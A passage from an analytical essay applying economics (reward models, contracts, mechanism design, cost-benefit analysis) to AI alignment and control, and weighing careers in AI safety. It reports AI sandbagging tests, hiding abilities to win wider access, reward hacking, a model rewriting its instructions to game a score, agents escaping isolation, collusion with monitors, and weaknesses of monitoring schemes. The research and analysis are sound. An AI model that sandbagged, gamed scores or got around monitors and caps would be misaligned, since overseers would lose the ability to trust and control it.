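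1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

If two options have equal scores, a judge has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scored option rises to 73 per cent with a lead of 1 and 88 per cent with a lead of 2. Training finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. Wang, Du and colleagues trained their scorers this way.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model of comparisons in 1927, and Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, developed a general theory of such choices in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden used related models to predict choices such as how commuters would travel, and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2000. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call learning people's preferences an old problem in economics.

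Bradley and Terry's method for measuring preferences has contributed to AI, but it gives limited support for putting institutions first. In 2017, 65 years after Bradley and Terry's paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the method to train AI systems from human preferences. It came from basic research on choice, not from reforming an institution, and it isn't a theory of incentives.

The method also ignores how strongly judges disagree, a weakness that matters more for AI than for many of its earlier uses. If 73 per cent of judges prefer an answer, its score leads by 1 whether the other judges mildly disagree or find the answer deeply offensive. Economists have long worked with models that allow for differences in taste, so AI researchers may be able to borrow more from them.

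### Predictions, later explanations and remedies

Economics has often explained AI failures only after researchers had found them. OpenAI described its boat-racing system in 2016, and two years later Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield presented it as an example of an incomplete contract. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the multitask model to explain why language models flatter users and write needlessly long answers, but both behaviors were already well known.

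Wang and Huang also want to predict failures before developers release a model. They prove that an agent will neglect whatever its evaluation does not cover, and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. However, the proof shows only that the result will fall short of the ideal, not how far. In the ten-hour example, a bonus of 0.2 causes a shortfall of only 1 in 25.

One proposed index for each quality of an answer combines the weight the evaluator gives it, the weight it deserves and how strongly the evaluator influences the agent. An index above 1 is supposed to mean the agent will put too much effort into that quality, but this can be wrong when another quality is even more overrated. Suppose an agent has ten hours for three equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The evaluator gives accuracy 1.1 times its proper weight, gives style ten times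 its proper weight and ignores brevity. If the evaluator and the true goal influence the agent equally, the index for accuracy is 1.05. Yet the agent spends only 0.35 hours on accuracy, compared with an ideal of 3.33, because style takes nearly all its time.

The index ranks the three qualities correctly, so it could still help developers decide what to check first. But they would need a list of everything that matters and how much each item matters, which they often lack.

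Wang and Huang also predict that evaluation will cover less as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the pairs. The warning is reasonable, although one test of the final result can catch faults from many pairs at once.

Wang, Du and colleagues provide better evidence about prediction, because they fixed their hypotheses before each experiment. As they expected, models learned whatever their own scorer overvalued. Another hypothesis came from the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that regulators from an industry tend to end up serving it. Scorers did give slightly higher marks to models from their own family, but models were no better at exploiting scorers from their own family. The scorer's training mattered much more.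 When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, rent fell from 42 to 17 per cent of the gain as the scorer's training data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons.

AI developers seem to have found one of the most important remedies, the penalty for drift, without help from economists. They use it to keep a model's writing fluent, as Wang, Lin and colleagues explain, but it also weakens the incentive to exploit a faulty score. Economics has more to offer on audits.

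The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime implies that, for people who care only about averages, a 2 per cent chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 5. Later research on crime suggests that certainty matters more than severity. Wang, Du and colleagues compared certainty and severity by auditing some of an AI model's answers during training. In each audit, they replaced the ordinary score with true quality and fined the model for excess rent. Two AI judges then compared its answers with those of the starting model.

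| Treatment | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, severe fines | 67.2% |
| Frequent audits, mild fines | 71.4% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower of two scorers' marks | 61.4% |

Frequent audits worked best of these, and the two common technical fixes did worse than doing nothing. But the audits' success may have little to do with how people respond to punishment. Wang, Du and colleagues found that a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate each adjustment of the weights, which makes training erratic. A tax evader may ignore a small risk of a ruinous fine, but a model in training does not weigh the risk at all. A lesson from human deterrence can therefore work for AI for a different reason, so developers need to test it on AI before relying on it.

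The researchers also tried auditing answers only when two scorers disagreed by more than a set amount. This method won 73.1 per cent of comparisons, the best result of any partial audit. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, much as taxpayers report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins, though this could have been chance. As the model changed, the share of answers that needed auditing rose from the planned 5 per cent to 8.2 per cent. Random audits, like the re-checks in Gujarat, improved the answers by about as much per audit, kept the number of audits fixed and left the model no threshold to learn.

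## Mechanism design when the agent's abilities and aims are unknown

A developer who sets a score or plans an audit has to guess what an AI system might do to get around it. Carlier and Davidson noted that most economic models avoid this problem by giving the principal a complete list of the agent's options. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops this assumption. The principal knows a few things the agent can do, but not what else the agent might be able to do or how likely each possibility is. She therefore judges each contract by the worst average result it could bring her.

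### A guarantee without a list of options

Suppose the agent can run a project that yields 50 or 150 with equal chance, for an average of 100. Running it costs him 25, and his pay cannot be negative. The principal offers him half of whatever he produces.

If he runs the project, he gains 50 − 25 = 25 on average. He may have other options that she has never thought of, but he will choose one only if it gains him at least 25 on average. Since no action has a negative cost, his pay must average at least 25 too. She keeps as much as she pays him, so she also averages at least 25, whatever he does.

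For any other share *s*, she keeps (1 − *s*)/*s* for every 1 she pays, and the same reasoning guarantees her

(1 − *s*)/*s* × (100*s* − 25).

This comes to 22.5 for a share of 40 per cent and 23.3 for a share of 60 per cent. The best share is the square root of the ratio of cost to average output, √(25/100), or 50 per cent.

If the principal knew that the agent could only run the project or do nothing, she would prefer to pay him a bonus of 50 when the project yields 150 and nothing when it yields 50. That would just cover his cost, and she would keep 75 on average instead of the 50 she keeps under the half share. But suppose he discovers a free trick that yields 150 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus, he gains 5 on average from the trick and nothing from running the project, so he uses the trick and she is left with 10. Under the half share, he would gain 7.5 from the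 trick and 25 from the project, so he would run the project.

A larger bonus would be safer, but even the best one, about 87, guarantees the principal only about 13. Carroll proves that no contract of any shape guarantees more than the best simple share. This may be one reason real contracts are often much simpler than the ones economists derive for a fully informed principal. Dütting and colleagues describe how a simple share also gives the best guarantee when the principal knows the cost and average output of every action but not how much the output varies.

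### An agent who can do serious damage

Suppose the agent can also take a gamble that costs him nothing and yields 1,000 or −5,000 with equal chance. Under the half share, he receives 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of 250. That is ten times what he gains from honest work, so he gambles. The principal keeps 500 or loses 5,000, an average loss of 2,250. The guarantee fails because she shares the gains with him but bears all the losses, so she no longer keeps as much as she pays him.

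Carroll's proof sets the worst possible output at zero, but he points out that the principal can adapt the contract to a lower minimum by paying the agent a share of everything above it. In the example, that minimum is −5,000. The best share is then about 7 per cent, so she would pay the agent an average of 357 for a project worth 100. The agent would no longer want to gamble, but because he might have some other option she does not know about, the most she can guarantee herself is an average loss of 589. Carroll's theorem still holds, but she would do better not to hire anyone.

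The guarantee also weakens if the agent might enjoy a bad action for its own sake. If an unknown action could give him a private benefit worth 24, the best guarantee falls from 25 to 9. If the benefit could be 75 or more, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where an agent could steal all the output. The model is just as unsuitable for an AI system that might care about something else more than its pay.

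The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists this gap as an open problem. Carroll's result assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, for instance through sabotage, and the Institute does not want to assume this about AI. It asks what rules would be best if making harm less likely also makes a system less useful. It also asks how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and what happens if agents can make credible promises by showing each other their code.

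### Honesty and obedience

The Institute helped to fund a new theory that starts from this kind of ignorance. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a designer who does not know what an AI agent wants, what it can do or what it knows. Their model has four steps:

1. The agent reports its aims and abilities. A report can be anything the designer observes beforehand, such as a test score.
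2. The designer responds with a recommended plan and a reward for each action, and may forbid some actions.
3. The agent learns more about the situation it is in.
4. The agent acts, whether or not it follows the recommendation.

The agent can misrepresent its abilities only by hiding them. A system that can write a working cyberattack can fail a test of that skill on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a system that cannot write one cannot pass the test.

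In school choice, the rules had to give families a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the city then assigned the places itself. An AI agent also acts, so the rules must give it a reason to obey as well. Rules that deter lying and disobedience separately may not deter an agent from combining them. Suppose the designer closely supervises any agent that admits to hacking skills, so that such an agent gains nothing by disobeying. An agent that hides the skills but then does only what the designer recommends also gains nothing. But it might gain a lot by hiding the skills, receiving wide access and then using the skills to disobey.

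Bergemann and colleagues prove that any result a designer can achieve with some set of rules is also achievable with rules under which the agent does best by being honest and obedient. Economists call this a revelation principle. It works because the designer can ask the agent what type it is, work out what that type would have done under the original rules, and recommend that. If the agent could gain by lying or disobeying under the new rules, it could have made the same gain under the old ones. Designers can therefore ignore more complicated schemes when searching for the best one, although the search may still be hard.

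### What a limit on discretion achieves

Most of their examples use one simple setting. Imagine that an AI agent decides how much to spend on each of a company's repairs. The right amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in thousands of pounds, and only the agent can see it. The company's loss is the square of the error, and the agent always prefers to spend 0.3 too much.

If the agent may spend what it likes, the loss is always 0.3² = 0.09. If the company fixes the amount at 0.5, the error can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and its square averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The fixed amount is slightly better on average, even though it uses none of the agent's information.

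A cap of 0.7 is better than either. When the right amount is below 0.4, which is 40 per cent of the time, the agent overspends by 0.3. Otherwise it spends exactly 0.7, so the error lies anywhere between 0.3 and −0.3 and its square averages 0.03. The average loss is

0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054.

With a bias of up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 minus the bias, and no other choice of permitted amounts does better.

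| Agent's bias | Loss with free choice | Loss with 0.5 fixed | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the agent's knowledge becomes worthless to the company. Below that, a misaligned agent can still be useful if its discretion is limited. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds, using a different method, that delegating a particular task to a misaligned agent can be rational, but that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

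Bergemann and colleagues also find that being more certain about an agent's bias can make things worse. With the best cap, a training method that always produces a bias of 0.35, which they describe as more interpretable, leads to a loss of 0.065. A method that produces a bias of 0.15 or 0.55 with equal chance leads to a loss of 0.062, because the cap restrains the more biased system while the less biased one makes good use of its freedom.

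That is an unusual meaning of the word, because people who try to interpret an AI system usually want to know what that particular system will do. If the company could find out whether the second method had produced a bias of 0.15 or 0.55, it could set a suitable cap each time and reduce the average loss to 0.051. So the result is not an argument against studying a finished model.

### When testing works

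AI companies often test a model's abilities to decide how widely to release it and with what safeguards. Bergemann and colleagues examine what happens if the model can choose to do badly on the test. In their analysis, the designer sets only a cap and knows how bias changes with ability. Under these conditions, testing works perfectly if more capable agents are less biased and is useless if they are more biased.

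Two equally likely systems can illustrate both cases. The weaker one cannot spend more than 0.9 on a repair, while the stronger one can spend any amount. If the weaker system has a bias of 0.3 and the stronger has none, the company should cap the weaker system's spending at 0.7 and let the stronger one spend freely. The stronger system has no reason to fail the test, because failing would get its spending capped. The weaker system would prefer no cap but cannot pass the test. The company therefore does as well as if it could see each system's ability and aims.

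Now suppose the stronger system has the bias. The company would like to cap it at 0.7 and leave the weaker one free, but then the stronger system would fail the test on purpose. The company's best option is to ignore the test and cap both at about 0.79. The average loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.027 if the company could tell the systems apart and 0.045 with no cap. So the shared cap still provides most of the possible benefit.

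If systems of middling ability are the most biased, the best rule gives many systems the same cap but allows more freedom to the most capable ones, which can prove their ability and so show that they are less biased.

Nobody knows which of these cases describes real AI. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with newer models does not settle the question, because the newer models recognised that they were in a simulation. A company that guessed wrongly could give the most freedom to the most dangerous system. Making abilities harder to hide would be safer. Bergemann and colleagues mention one technique, adding a little random noise to a model in the hope of revealing abilities it has concealed.

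The model's memory also matters. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which studies how to limit the harm from an AI that may secretly want to hurt its user, describes a 2024 result by Chen and colleagues. If a misaligned AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, the AI will either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection, and the principal does as well as possible. This depends on the AI being unable to tell which situations are tests, and recent models increasingly suspect that they are being tested.

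### Letting one AI system control another

People may not be able to judge a very capable AI system, so Bergemann and colleagues consider using a weaker one to monitor it. The monitor cannot do the task, but it can detect how biased the stronger system is. The monitor may also be biased. The table gives the company's loss in the repair example if the monitor prefers to spend 0.1 too much.

| What the monitor can do | Stronger system has no bias | Stronger system has a bias of 0.3 |
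|---|---|---|
| Approve its use or fix spending at 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which amounts to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the stronger system's reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power reduces the damage from a biased system but does some harm if the system is unbiased. Rewards are the most powerful tool because they can cancel a bias completely. Deducting 0.6 from the stronger system's reward for every unit it spends lowers its preferred spending by 0.3, which removes its bias. The monitor deducts only 0.4 because it prefers to leave a bias of 0.1.

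Bergemann and colleagues find a way to correct even this. The company gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the stronger system might have. Each schedule also includes rewards for two extreme spending levels that would be very bad for the monitor. The stronger system always spends the right amount if the monitor picks the schedule for its true bias, but sometimes jumps to one of the extremes if the monitor picks any other. The monitor therefore picks honestly, and the company only needs to know a limit on how large the monitor's bias could be, not the bias itself.

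The proof assumes that the monitor never makes a mistake. Suppose it underestimates the bias by 0.05, and the upper extreme is 1.8, as in one of the paper's illustrations. The stronger system will then spend 1.8 on the 5 per cent of repairs that need the most money, and the average loss will be about 0.036. With a simple deduction, the same mistake would produce a loss of only 0.0025. As in Carroll's example, a scheme that works by making a harmful action tempting becomes dangerous if its assumptions are wrong.

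Another of their schemes scores each agent on how well its report predicts the other agents' reports. In theory, this can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, but the designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and the rewards may have to be very large. Honesty is also only one equilibrium, and the agents might settle on another. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work.

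### Whether AI models act like economic agents

All these results assume that the agent chooses whatever is best for it under the rules. Researchers have been testing language models in such situations since at least 2023, when Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin Men* reported that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. Those models are long out of date, and newer experiments can test the theory's predictions more exactly.

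Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around costly help. Each agent has to choose from a list with one unsafe option, which only another agent can uncover. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to find its partner's unsafe option. In the most controlled version, the partner always makes good use of the help. The team's success is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a fixed share of it. A self-interested agent should therefore help only if

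share > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.1, its share has to exceed 0.45. Helping would benefit the team as a whole even with a much smaller share.

Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of the five leading models switched from not helping to helping close to the predicted point. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would leave it 0.05 worse off, helped 69 per cent of the time when helping would leave it no better or worse off, and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra's switch was almost as sharp.

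Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98 per cent of the decisions in which helping was against its own interest, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of such decisions, but in only 15 per cent of those where the loss was just 0.05. It must have helped more often when the loss was larger, which simple self-interest cannot explain.

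Fable 5 was not generous in every version of the game, either. When its partner was also free to choose, it helped in 56 per cent of cases with no fee and in only 6 per cent with a fee of 0.15, and the team never succeeded. A designer who had seen only one version would have badly misjudged the model's behaviour in the other.

Malenfant then let models rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which the model paid to uncover the unsafe option fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. It had learned that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one, so it could avoid that option without help. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and in another variation to zero. The shortcut was an unknown action of the sort Carroll had in mind, because the score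 rewarded success and the model found a cheaper way to succeed than the designer had intended.

Other researchers ask models directly what they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes involving animals, countries, religions and policies. For each model and subject, a single ranking predicted 94 per cent of further choices on average. The models' choices look consistent, like those of an agent in economic theory, but the title refers to a gap between these preferences and what the models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. An employer can offer staff the longer holidays they want, but nobody seems to have found an equivalent incentive that works on a language model.

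Consistency also depends on the kind of question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice, but treats whether irrelevant features affect their answers as a separate question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge what a person would want. If someone would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, they should be willing to pay 10 to swap the second for the first. The models' judgments were not consistent enough in this way for one set of values to summarise them. This is a problem for an AI agent that shops or negotiates for someone, even if its own aims are harmless.

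*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so they are not evidence of stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as applying to a model under a given set of instructions. They expect commercial pressure to make future systems more consistent. That is plausible, since customers want reliable agents, but a consistent system could still be wrong.

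Economists can relax some of these assumptions. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) designs contracts for an agent that misunderstands how its actions affect the world. In the paper's simulations, the principal promised such an agent more but ended up paying it less, because the agent overestimated how often it would earn the payments. But even this agent chooses the best option according to its own beliefs, and the experiments with language models cast doubt on whether those models do.

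### What a reward means to a trained system

Bergemann and colleagues model an AI agent's payoff as the designer's reward plus whatever the agent already values. This makes sense for an agent that understands the offered reward and cares about it, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to in Malenfant's game, where the payoffs were only numbers in the text it read.

Rewards in training, by contrast, help create the aims that the theory takes as given. Deducting 0.6 per unit of spending would correct a finished agent with a fixed bias of 0.3. If a developer made the same deduction during training, the system might learn to penalize spending by some other amount, or to spend less only on the kinds of repair it was trained on. The developer would have to measure the bias again after training.

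AISI's research agenda points out that an AI that knows it is in training may want to avoid having its preferences changed. It could then have a reason to behave well that disappears when training ends.

*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for using these methods on AI, assumed that agents would pursue the objectives they acquired in training. Its example is the rule for dividing a cake in which one agent cuts and the other chooses first. The rule produces equal slices if both agents want as much cake as possible. If training left the cutter with some other aim, such as finishing quickly, the slices could be any size.

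Bergemann and colleagues, like Christiano, warn that weeding out models caught misbehaving can favour those that only appear well behaved. This has the same result as a deliberate plan to deceive, even if the AI doesn't want anything. Their results about hidden abilities are therefore worth taking seriously even for systems that don't understand incentives. But unlike a rational agent, a system shaped by selection might not respond to a new rule the first time it meets one.

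Some misaligned behaviour may also have no incentive behind it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes AI shopping agents that recommend more expensive products to users who seem wealthy. The tendency is strongest when the user asks them not to. Nobody pays these agents a commission, so removing one can't fix the behaviour. The paper measures how their recommendations change with the user's wealth, without assuming that the agents have intentions or even preferences in the economist's sense.

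*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is only an incentive if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, so designers should also measure how much behaviour changes when the terms change. For example, a company could double the reward for reporting errors and count how many more errors the agent reports. If it reports no more than before, a cleverer reward schedule is unlikely to help.

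Limits on what an agent can do depend much less on its psychology than rewards do. A spending cap of 0.7 stops an agent from spending 0.8 whether it wants money, dislikes being switched off or has no stable preferences. The company still has to estimate the agent's bias to choose a good cap, and the cap works only if the agent can't get around it. Economic theory assumes it can't, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first escaped the isolation that OpenAI intended for them.

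## Comparing the payoffs

An economist choosing whether to study hospital payments or AI has to compare a benefit that researchers can measure with one they can only guess at. A small model, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows which guesses matter.

Let *b* be the good that a year of institutional work does now, and let *v* be the value for advanced AI of a year of direct work by a specialist. Carry-over, *s*, is the share of *v* that institutional work also yields, so a year of institutional work is worth *b* + *sv*. The person choosing may be less productive than a specialist at direct work. A year of it is therefore worth *pv*, where *p* is 1 for a specialist and lower for most other people. Institutional work wins when

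*b* > (*p* − *s*)*v*.

Suppose *b* is 1 and *s* is 0.02. A machine-learning specialist has a *p* of 1, and an economist with no training in machine learning has a *p* of 0.05.

| Researcher | *v* | Value of institutional work | Value of direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning specialist | 2 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Machine-learning specialist | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Economist | 2 | 1.04 | 0.1 |
| Economist | 100 | 3 | 5 |

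The economist should work on institutions if *v* is 2 and on AI if *v* is 100. The specialist should work on AI in both cases, especially since they would probably be worse than the economist at reforming hospital payments. The better choice switches from institutions to AI at a *v* of about 33 for the economist and about 1 for the specialist. If *v* were 10, the economist should work on institutions and the specialist on AI, even if they agreed on every number in the model.

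When the stakes are high, the immediate benefit hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether carry-over (*s*) is larger than *p*. Nobody has measured either. If *s* were 0.06 instead of 0.02, the economist's institutional work would be worth 7 when *v* is 100, compared with 5 for direct work, and it would stay ahead at any higher *v*. Theories of pay and contracts have carried over to AI only in part, so a low *s* seems reasonable, but the evidence is too weak to tell 0.02 from 0.06.

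### What the stakes are worth

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the danger from AI the way American agencies value safety rules, at about $10 million per life saved. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. Jones gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

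Jones then models a single risk of extinction about ten years away and works out how much to spend each year until then. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

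These results seem too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. But 15.8 per cent of $85,000, paid every year for ten years, comes to about $134,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in decades. If both are measured in years, the best level of spending in the main case is zero.

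There is still a case for spending after the correction, but the optimal amount depends much more on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At a risk of 5 per cent, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year.

For someone choosing a career, the total matters less than what the next year of work would achieve. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. If another $1 billion of direct work removed one ten-thousandth of this risk, the benefit would be $3.4 billion, or 3.4 times the cost. If it removed a hundredth, the benefit would be 340 times the cost. So if institutional work only just repays its cost, *v* is about 3 in the first case and 340 in the second, even though the stakes are the same. The best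 institutional reforms may return ten times their cost or more, which would reduce both figures to a tenth or less.

Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes. Jones had to assume how effective spending would be, and he varied that assumption over nearly its whole possible range in his simulations. Justifying a high *v* therefore requires evidence that direct work succeeds as well as evidence that the danger is great.

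### Counting future generations

Some people would put *v* far above 300, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this reasoning weakens as the danger grows.

His simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent, surviving this century secures an average of five centuries of value, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk is only 2 per cent, survival secures an average of 50 centuries, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 0.002 × 50, also 0.1 centuries. People who think the danger is ten times greater therefore have no more reason to reduce it by a tenth. They have less reason to reduce it by a fixed amount, such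 as one percentage point, because humanity would probably not last long even if it survived this century.

Growth raises these values but doesn't help the pessimist much. If the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, the twentieth 400 times as much, and so on, the same cut is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 495 when it is 2 per cent.

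Reducing this century's risk becomes much more valuable if the present is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 1,000 more. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent therefore adds about 20 centuries in expectation, compared with 0.1 if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall in risk. Anyone who relies on that fall to justify direct work would have to explain why aligned AI would keep later dangers low, including dangers from people who use AI for their own ends.

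His argument does not affect Jones's method, which counts only people alive now. Even a tenth of a century's value for all of humanity is enormous, though one researcher can take credit for only a tiny part of any such reduction. But the argument makes it unreasonable to assume that *v* must be in the millions just because the future could be long.

### How much time is left

The value of research can depend as much on its timing as on its subject. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later find that it was the wrong kind, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools have made the problem easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the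 same research done later, but that helping the field grow, or finding out which direction it should take, might be worth ten times as much if done early.

Ord made exceptions for research that has to start early because each step depends on the one before, and for early research needed to find out whether a danger is real. He also had 25 to 35 years in mind, based on the forecasts of the time. His argument and Hanson's advice to wait are both weaker now that researchers can study real failures of AI agents. Training economists who understand AI would have met Ord's description of good early work, but most reforms of hospitals or schools would not, because they don't create money, influence or skills that people could later redirect to AI.

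In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks it is as likely to arrive before 2038 as after, and that it has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book that takes five years to have an effect would therefore keep about 80 per cent of its expected value.

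Other forecasts leave less time. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, which gives the chance that work will be ready in time.

| Work is ready by | Chance that such AI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% |
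| January 2033 | 37% |
| January 2037 | 24% |

Carry-over usually takes longer than direct work because a researcher has to learn something from an institution, someone has to test it on AI, and developers then have to adopt it. Suppose carry-over takes until 2037, while direct work is ready by 2029. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a carry-over of 0.02 would shrink to 0.02 × 0.24 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.007. Ord's forecast reduces the value of slow work less. He gives a 90 per cent chance that transformative AI is more than three years away and a 50 per cent chance that it is more than twelve years away. If direct work takes three years and carry-over takes twelve, the 0.02 falls only to 0.011.

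Short timelines can also reduce the benefit of improving today's institutions. A reform that takes six years to reach a whole state, as Gujarat's did, may have little time to help anyone before AI changes the industries it regulates. But a quick reform, such as New York's school match, would deliver many of its benefits before transformative AI arrives under either forecast.

Ord still warns against giving up on slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival, because it is often several times better than the next option. He also thinks that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work now. So someone with an unusually good institutional project should probably continue it, while someone who is undecided has a reason to try direct work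 first.

### How crowded the field is

In 2025, organisations that focus on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom roughly 600 did technical research. This count leaves out many people in universities and companies who work on the same problems. Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026, 8.3 per cent of all their accepted papers. In 2019, those two and a third conference accepted nine in total. Fewer than one in six of the 2026 papers had a clear link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Much of the growth has therefore come from outside these groups.

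Funding has grown even faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. The known figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million. Some of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and growing the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

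Much more money may soon be available for AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. TNW also points out that a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce the money for checking them.

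More spending should lower the value of the next dollar, since funders support the best projects first. Suppose the field's total value grows with the square root of its spending. Tripling spending would then reduce the value of the next dollar by 42 per cent, taking *v* from 100 to 58. Spending would have to grow 2,500-fold to bring *v* down to 2. If *v* really was 100 a few years ago, crowding has probably not made direct work a bad choice for specialists, but it could easily change the answer for an economist for whom the choice was already close.

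A large supply of money can also make a skilled researcher more valuable. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. Yet many researchers who want to do this work can't get funding. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute set up, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first round and chose 60. The fund had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

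Both accounts can be true, because experienced researchers who can lead a project or supervise others are much scarcer than people who want to join the field. The UK AI Security Institute initially planned to invite more applications in summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, so some good applicants may have to look elsewhere.

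How much an applicant adds depends largely on what would have happened to the money otherwise. Suppose an economist wins a grant that would have gone to someone 90 per cent as productive. The economist adds only a tenth of *pv* to the field, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. If the money would have gone unspent for lack of good projects, the economist adds all of *pv*. The same comparison applies to institutional work, where a reform may need one more persistent researcher or already have several.

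### What economists can contribute

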